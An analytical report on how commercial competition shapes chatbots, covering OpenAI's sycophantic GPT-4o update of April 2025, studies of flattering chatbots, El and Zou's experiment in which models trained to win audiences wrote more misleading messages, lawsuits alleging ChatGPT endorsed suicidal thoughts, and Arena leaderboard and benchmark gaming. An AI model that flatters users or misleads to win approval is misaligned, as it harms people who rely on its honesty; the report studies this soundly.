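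So far, competition seems to have helped paying customers more than free users. Large buyers can bargain; for example, EconoTimes reports that in December OpenAI offered California's public agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user and half off usage. A subscription lets individuals avoid ads at both OpenAI and Anthropic. People who can't afford one must accept ads or fewer messages in ChatGPT, a weaker model in Gemini, or the free version of Claude. Anthropic can afford to keep that version free of ads largely because of its revenue from businesses.

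## Does competing for users make chatbots more flattering or habit-forming?

Competition gives developers a reason to release the version of a chatbot that people like best, and people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an unusually flattering version of ChatGPT because users had preferred it in tests. The episode is good evidence that seeking users' approval can lead to sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy or their own interests). It is weaker evidence that competition is to blame, because a company with no rivals could have run the same tests and made the same mistake.

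### How approval can turn into flattery

Developers measure how much people like a chatbot by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, asking people to choose between two answers, adding up the time people spend using it, or calculating a return rate, which is the share of users who come back the next day or week. These measures can give different results. For example, someone who looks up a recipe every evening returns often but spends little time. None of the measures directly records whether an answer was good for the person who got it.

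Users' approval can shape a chatbot during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. If users' ratings count towards the score, the model learns to write what users rate highly. Approval can also affect which version a company releases after training. In A/B testing, the company gives different versions of the model to small groups of users and compares the results. If it releases the version that users rate highest or return to most often, it selects for whatever made people like that version, even if nobody at the company wanted that quality.

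Flattery can do well in both cases because the harm it does often comes later. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a café. One version of the chatbot praises the idea, and another points out that the rent is higher than the café's likely revenue. The person may give the praise a thumbs-up immediately and lose the money a year later, but the rating will still count as a success.

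Competition makes such results harder to ignore, since a company that rejects its most popular version may lose users to a rival that releases its own. Public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes also give companies an incentive to release the versions users prefer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

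OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. A small change in the weights can reverse which answer a model learns to prefer. For example, an honest answer might score 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66 if the main reward has a weight of 80% and approval 20%, but the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68 if the weights are 60% and 40%. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

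OpenAI's tests gave little warning. The new version did well on fixed sets of questions, including those about behaviour, and users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

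OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

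*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes the decision using interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had made many candidate versions of the update and tried a handful on users. The clear favourite was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to praise users and keep conversations going, and three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel about the problem.

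In its explanations, OpenAI says that its A/B tests track usage patterns, but it doesn't give return rates as a reason for releasing HH. The employees' account, however, suggests that the flattering version won partly because it brought people back. The account doesn't include the size of the difference, and HH may have had other improvements that users liked.

Neither account names a rival as the reason for the release. OpenAI became interested in how often users came back when ChatGPT succeeded commercially. In early 2023 Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, had an audience measurement company track how often people used it. He said this was controversial with colleagues who cared more about impressive research and asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT.

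Users quickly noticed HH's flattery. When someone mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Users' complaints forced OpenAI to act within days, which suggests that a company can lose goodwill by flattering people too much.

But OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman admitted that more than one update had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A milder form of the obvious flattery that users had rejected therefore remained in the default model.

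### Return rates and the "code orange"

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, that in October Turley declared a "code orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

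This message is the most direct evidence that competition affected how OpenAI thought about ChatGPT's personality, because in it the head of the product cited both competitive pressure and users' lack of attachment to a safer model. But like Altman's code red memo in December, it was meant to motivate staff.

OpenAI's target was fairly modest. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about 25 million a month that winter, or roughly 8% between the middle of October and the end of the year. If daily users increased at a similar rate, OpenAI could have met its target through ordinary growth, without making anyone more dependent on ChatGPT. But the company may not have known in October how fast ChatGPT would grow.

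Other decisions that month made ChatGPT friendlier again. Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and users could choose a personality such as "friendly", "candid" or "quirky". He also promised erotic conversations for adults. In April, OpenAI was already planning to offer a choice of personalities, which it presented as a response to the sycophancy problem because one default couldn't suit 500 million people. So the code orange can't have originated that feature, though it may have given OpenAI another reason to want it.

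OpenAI was still losing paying subscribers the following spring, at a rate that Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes as a continuing challenge. A company losing subscribers has an obvious interest in a chatbot that people feel attached to, but no leaked memo shows OpenAI's managers asking for more flattery.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some people had become attached to GPT-4o and said losing it was like losing a friend. After they protested in August 2025, OpenAI brought the model back as an option. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February, and people protested again. According to Fortune (2026), they complained that the newest model, GPT-5.2, wasn't on the same wavelength.

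By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Fortune estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, the number would be closer to 900,000. OpenAI was prepared to disappoint this small share of ChatGPT's users.

The protests are evidence that some people will fight to keep an agreeable chatbot, but not that flattery was the reason. GPT-4o's fans may have liked its warmth or writing style, or just been used to it. A model can be warm without agreeing with everything a person says, so OpenAI could in principle satisfy many of these users without making ChatGPT sycophantic.

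### Do people return to a flattering chatbot?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of flattery on 2,405 people in three experiments. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Half talked to a version that endorsed their behaviour, and half to one that disapproved of it.

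After a single conversation, the people who had talked to the sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and the chatbot as more trustworthy, and they rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale, or 13%. Cheng and colleagues did not follow people afterwards to measure how many came back.

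The experiment also had no neutral version. People may have been avoiding the chatbot that criticised them more than seeking out the one that praised them. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found people often took neutral answers as agreement. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may react differently.

Both this experiment and OpenAI's tests of HH found that people liked the more agreeable version and were more inclined to return to it. The two are more convincing together than separately, because OpenAI observed what real users did over time but didn't isolate flattery from the update's other changes, while Cheng and colleagues isolated flattery but measured only people's intentions.

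*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a chatbot that actively supports people's views with a neutral one that offers several perspectives and, in two of its studies, also with one that challenges people's views. As its title indicates, flattery from a chatbot can affect how people feel about each other. That could make a chatbot habit-forming even if people don't enjoy it more over time, because they would be comparing it with friends and relatives who had come to feel harder to talk to.

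Heavy use is easier to measure than habit. In late 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, but lonely or troubled people may also turn to a chatbot more often.

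OpenAI later checked a sample of conversations from after GPT-5's release and found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on what OpenAI counted as attachment.

Other developers' models flatter users too. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including ones from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and found that on average they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

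Competition might explain why so many companies' models flatter users, but so might a shared training method. Most developers train their models on people's judgements of which answers are better, and people probably prefer answers that agree with them whether or not the developer has rivals. Anyone can download and run seven of the 11 models without visiting the developer's app, so an attempt to increase visits is a poor explanation for their flattery.

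Some users notice chatbots' flattery and object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of comments by ChatGPT users, found people who had stopped having conversations with it and used it only for practical tasks. Many thought the flattery was a deliberate business decision to keep them coming back. People who comment on sycophancy are more likely than others to have noticed it, so these comments can't show how common such reactions are.

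Knowing that chatbots flatter people may not stop users from believing what a chatbot tells them about their own quarrels. Dan Jurafsky, senior author of the study by Cheng and colleagues, told Stanford University (2026) that users know that models flatter people. Yet participants in the experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

The effect also depends on the task. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites earlier studies in which more agreement did not always lead to more trust or better results. In a technical task, agreement can stop people from correcting a mistake, but they may soon discover that something doesn't work. Someone who gets bad advice about a family argument may never discover that it was bad. Competition is therefore more likely to discourage flattery in coding tools than in personal advice.

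### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train a model specifically to beat a competitor. They used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign messages from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay truthful.

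For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two competing messages. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then played 20 audience members with different biographies, who commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the first model on the messages that won the most votes. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. For each task, they used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

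The table shows the results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the untrained one. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that GPT-4o judged to be misleading about the product or to contain disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
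| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. In one of them, the trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. A trained sales model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Both models also used more populist language in the election task and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in social media posts.

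The percentage increases can make small changes look large. Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by 40%, but only from about 9 to 13 in 1,024, and its win rate hardly changed. The paper's summary also combines results from different models. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, but the version of Llama that made this gain had only 5.7% more. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain with 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model.

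The results also depended on how El and Zou described the imaginary audience. When they gave each member's age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of a biography, misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased, but disinformation in the election task did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

A simulated audience is a poor substitute for customers. GPT-4o mini can't order the watch case, find that it isn't silicone and leave a bad review. It may also favour writing that resembles its own. Real people can look up a death toll or remember that a company misled them, and El and Zou acknowledge that this might reduce the problem.

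They checked one result with people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained version of Llama and one by the untrained version. They chose the trained version's as more likely to make them buy in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost exactly the simulated rate. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive to real people. But the participants didn't buy anything, so the test couldn't show how buyers would react to discovering that a claim was false.

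The experiment also tested persuasion of third parties, which is a different task from flattering a chatbot's own user, and companies train their chatbots on many goals besides winning. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so some of the increase could come from any additional training. Their experiment makes it more plausible that competition for approval can make models less honest, even when their instructions forbid dishonesty, but it can't be used to estimate how much this has affected ChatGPT or Gemini.

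### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would examine whether OpenAI had rushed to release an unsafe model, GPT-4o, in May 2024 in the hope of winning "the AI race".

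Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released HH to all users, so that release can't have contributed to his death. If sycophancy did contribute, it came from earlier versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's later tests for an unusually flattering update might not have caught it.

OpenAI expressed sympathy for the family and, after they sued, acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that the company has argued in court that Raine misused ChatGPT and that its own liability is limited. The company gave the court transcripts of his chats under seal, and OpenAI (2025) said it would follow the court's decision on which to make public.

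Many similar cases have followed. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered courts to handle a group of them, including the Raines', together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The proceedings are still at an early stage, and the judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

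In a separate federal case, a man's estate claims that ChatGPT drove him to kill his mother and himself. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) reports that in April 2026 a judge allowed the case to continue alongside a state case brought by the mother's estate. The decision did not address whether ChatGPT was to blame.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and a federal judge sent its case back to a state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Eight more states sued on 14 October. The main accusation, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried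 to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent.

The number of lawsuits doesn't make this allegation more likely to be true, especially since the eight states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints are identical. But the cases could produce much better evidence than the public has now. If courts require OpenAI to hand over test results and internal messages, those records may show how much HH raised return rates and whether managers knowingly accepted more flattery in exchange.

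### What holds flattery back

After the April update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks and stop a release over a problem with a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so competition had not forced OpenAI to do without one. Such tests cost little compared with training a model, and a developer can use them without telling its rivals anything.

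GPT-5 seems to have been a real improvement. In October 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found it much better in simulated crises, but still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions and alerts for parents when their children indicate plans to harm themselves.

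OpenAI released this safer model while its rivals were gaining on it, which is evidence that competition doesn't always make chatbots worse. The code orange two months later suggests that releasing it hurt ChatGPT's growth, or at least that Turley thought so. Growth did slow that winter, but Google was also improving Gemini, and no public figures separate the two causes.

A chatbot company also has less reason than a social network to keep people talking, because a subscriber who pays a fixed monthly price costs more to serve with every extra hour of conversation. Advertising gives a company more reason to prolong conversations, as Anthropic argued when it decided to keep ads out of Claude.

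Companies can also win users by earning their trust, but this doesn't always favour honesty. People left or complained when they noticed HH's flattery, and Claude has kept its users almost as well as ChatGPT without advertising. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, so a reputation for honesty helps a company only if its users can tell whether a chatbot is being honest or just agreeing with them.

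OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but it could still pursue a higher return rate. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong described the company's aim as "healthy engagement" and told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI also tracks how many people come back, which it treats as a sign that they find the chatbot useful. But people may return because the chatbot solved a problem or because it praised them, and both raise the return rate. To tell the difference, OpenAI would have to compare how sycophantic each candidate version is with how often people come back to it. It has not published such a comparison for HH or any later model.

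## Do benchmark rankings steer what gets built?

OpenAI keeps its comparisons of ChatGPT versions private, but a similar contest has run in public since 2023. Arena, a website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, lets anyone send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by these votes, while most other rankings come from fixed tests.

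Rankings have influenced how OpenAI trained ChatGPT and which model Meta entered on Arena. They have been less useful for predicting which company wins paying customers.

### How votes become a ranking

Simply counting wins would favour a model that had met only weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method that also produces rankings in sport. It gives every competitor a positive number for its strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Arena converts the strengths into ratings like those of chess players. If A's rating is *d* points higher than B's, then

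chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Suppose that model A beats model B in 64 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A is never compared with C. A is then 64/36, or about 1.78, times as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as C. The gap between two ratings is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength ratio, so A is 100 points above B, and B is 70 above C. If C has a rating of 1,000, B has 1,070 and A has 1,170. Multiplying the ratios gives 2.67, so A should beat C about 73% of the time. Real votes are not this consistent, so the software calculates the ratings that make the whole set of votes most likely.

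A hundred votes are too few for a precise rating. A's true lead over B could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 175 points. After 3,000 votes split the same way, the range would be about 87 to 113. Even a precisely measured lead can be too small to matter, since a model that is 10 points ahead wins only about 51 votes in 100.

The method also relies on the mix of prompts staying the same, but it changes. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that Arena retired during that period kept a rating based mostly on English prompts, even if it would have done well in Russian or Chinese.

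### Why developers care about their rank

A high rank is useful advertising. Meta included an Arena score when it launched Llama 4. When Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on Arena in November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported this as a sign that OpenAI's lead was in danger. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue that company announcements have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where people compare models.

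A firm that wants to buy access to a model can't test dozens of them, so it probably uses published scores to choose a few to try. The effect of rankings on share prices is harder to establish. The fall in American technology shares after DeepSeek's success probably had more to do with its low costs than with any ranking.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues accused Arena of favouring large companies. They analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers and found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and didn't have to publish the scores. In March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions, or 43 including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google tested 10 between January and March, and the start-up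 Reka tested one.

Testing many versions raises the best score even if all of them are equally good, because some will be lucky with the voters. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

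Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error, so they showed no real difference. But a developer that can test both copies and publish the higher score still benefits from chance differences in scores.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two estimates from a simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. They can't both follow from the same assumptions, because testing more versions should produce a larger gain. The versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the 100-point gain and about 27 to produce the 50-point gain. Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily.

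Arena estimates that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes for each version, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points above the average. An advantage from luck disappears as new votes come in, but if voters really prefer some versions to others, the developer keeps the gain. Arena considers this a real improvement in the model, while Singh and colleagues worry that the model may be better only at pleasing Arena's voters.

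Developers can also learn from Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. To measure how much such data could help, they trained three versions of a small Cohere model and compared each with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons. The version whose training data was 70% from Arena won 49.9%, but it scored slightly lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (65.9% instead of 66.5%).

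The experiment shows that a model can get better at Arena's kind of prompt without getting better at other tasks. But as Arena pointed out, another AI model judged the answers, so the result can't be used to predict how many votes the trained version would get from people. The experiment also doesn't show that OpenAI or Google trained on the data this way.

Arena also denied favouring anyone. It said its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Large companies may still have benefited most, since they have more versions to test. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, because Cohere competes with the companies at the top of the ranking and Arena needs those companies to supply their models.

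### Llama 4 Maverick

That same month, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1,417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the model tested was different from the one people could download. Meta's announcement, which Willison quotes, attributes the score to an "experimental chat version", a phrase readers could easily take to mean the released product.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests on 8 April. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that when Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked below rivals that were already months old.

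A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its results. But Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was senior at Meta, but he was about to start a competing company and openly criticized his employer. The published votes are stronger evidence because anyone could read the answers.

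Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, ranked the downloadable Maverick 15th of the 101 models it tracked when Maverick was released. Maverick was therefore a respectable model, but Meta had made it look like one of the two best in the world.

Arena has since changed several rules. In 2024, the site's operator at the time required a listed model to stay available for at least two weeks (LMSYS, 2024). The minimum is now 30 days. In September 2025, Arena began marking a score as preliminary if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release, and it removes the mark after enough new votes. It had originally planned to do this only when a developer tested more than 10 models at once. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its rules of 30 April, addressed the Maverick problem by requiring a developer that wants an official score shortly before release to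 confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until Arena can test it again.

But Arena has not accepted the two main proposals in *The Leaderboard Illusion*: publishing every private score and limiting each developer to testing about three versions at once. Arena's latest rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several versions privately and withdraw them. Developers can no longer easily advertise a model that nobody else can use, but they can still choose which version to release based on how well each version does with Arena's voters.

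### Tests that wear out

Fixed tests have a different weakness because their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and developers soon routinely included their scores in launch announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended that other companies do the same.

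OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed to solve. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test, for example, required a function name that the problem's description never mentioned, so a correct program that used another name would fail. That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could solve any of them honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

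OpenAI also used one model to question three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. This can happen without cheating, because developers commonly train models on public code. But OpenAI found that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, so a higher score could just reflect more exposure to the answers.

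OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken, so at least 10 percentage points of the best score must have come from broken problems. Models can pass some of these because the tests accept incomplete solutions.

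Competition probably makes benchmarks stop distinguishing the leading models sooner. When every announcement includes a benchmark score, each developer has a reason to work on whatever raises it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how developers can raise scores without training on the test questions, by choosing training examples that closely resemble them. Scores also rise because models genuinely improve. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* compares Maverick's 0% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 with a best score of 96%. With a best score that high, the test can still identify a weak model but can hardly separate the leading ones.

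*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) found that worn-out tests appear less often in the reports developers publish with new models. OpenAI now favours private problems written by experts. In its GDPval test, for example, trained reviewers judge the whole answer. Private problems are less likely to end up in a model's training data, but they also make it harder for outsiders to check the scores.

### Which scores do companies publish?

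A developer can make a model look better by leaving its worst test results out of the announcement. Baack and colleagues collected every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks. Only one developer mentioned each of 63.2% of them, and 38.5% were mentioned for only one model. The most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

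Developers described the same test differently. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or of an agent's abilities, and xAI once used it to show "cost-efficient intelligence".

This variety makes it easy to hide a poor result, but it doesn't prove that developers did so. An image model needs different tests from a coding model, and companies have good reason to replace a test that no longer distinguishes between models. Baack and colleagues also left out system cards, where a company may publish results that its announcement omits.

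Two studies that looked for inflated scores found little sign of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated ability on tests for which leading developers had published scores with their estimated ability on other tests. If developers were tuning models to the published tests or reporting only good results, estimated ability should have been noticeably higher on those tests. The difference was small and not statistically significant. However, the study counted a test as published if a single leading developer had reported one score on it, so it could easily miss one company's tuning for one test.

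Epoch AI tested eight developers' best models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its scores were close to the published ones, including for Maverick (67% measured, 69.8% published). Of the seven scores reported by the developers themselves, six were slightly higher than Epoch AI's. The average difference across all seven was about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Developers seem to report this test honestly, but an accurate score can still mislead if a company publishes it because the model did worse on everything else.

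Outsiders can seldom check this thoroughly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark and found that 98.2% of them had results from only one party. That party was often an independent tester, so the figure doesn't measure how much people rely on developers for results. But 96.5% of the results it examined lacked some of the information another tester would need to repeat them.

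### Did the rankings change the products?

The best evidence that rankings steered what got built comes from OpenAI, where Sam Altman tied a decision about training directly to a public ranking in his code red memo. He made "better use of user signals" the top priority and gave an example: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena" (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, *Wall Street Journal*; reprinted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*).

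People who worked on GPT-4o told the *Journal* that OpenAI had trained it heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers. Early versions showed little improvement on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning, but one did far better than expected when the company entered it anonymously on Arena. Engineers kept using the same kind of data in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that too much of it could make the model unsafe. Training on users' approval later contributed to ChatGPT's flattery. OpenAI says it has since limited the influence of this data on training.

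However, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to use these signals, because they increased ChatGPT's daily users, a number that staff could follow on internal dashboards. OpenAI might have trained GPT-4o in much the same way without Arena. The ranking probably strengthened the existing commercial case for doing so.

Developers can more easily use a ranking to choose between finished versions of a model. Singh and colleagues explain that a developer usually ends up with several candidates, each slightly better at different tasks, so a clear lead on Arena can settle which one it releases. Meta, however, submitted a model built to please Arena's voters and then released a different one, so the ranking did not necessarily change what its customers received.

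High scores have not reliably won customers. When Gemini 3 led Arena in late 2025, Anthropic had edged ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients, the *Journal* reported. Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which is too short for many programming tasks businesses give Claude. Around the same time, Altman told staff that OpenAI's next model already outperformed Gemini 3, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. He still ordered them to make ChatGPT faster and more reliable, so he evidently didn't think a better score would be enough.

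OpenAI has admitted that it did well on coding benchmarks while neglecting what programmers needed. This suggests that rankings mattered too much inside OpenAI, although it is sometimes cited as evidence that they matter little. Anthropic's success with programmers made the mistake expensive for OpenAI. Customers can therefore correct a company that focuses too much on scores, but in this case it took many months.

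### What the scores are good for

Without benchmarks, people choosing a chatbot would have to rely on advertising and their own brief trials. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* advises readers to take large gaps between models' scores seriously but give small ones little weight, since differences in method or selective reporting can easily outweigh them. A model that solves 30% of a set of problems is almost certainly worse at that kind of work than one that solves 70%, even if some of the problems are faulty.

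Scores are most useful when one independent group tests every model in the same way. In February 2026 the team behind SWE-bench tested the leading models, using the same simple agent for each. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because they did not come from the models' developers. The shared method could make the comparison fairer, but the problems came from public software projects, so the models might still have remembered some of the answers.

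## Does competition shorten safety testing and hurry releases?

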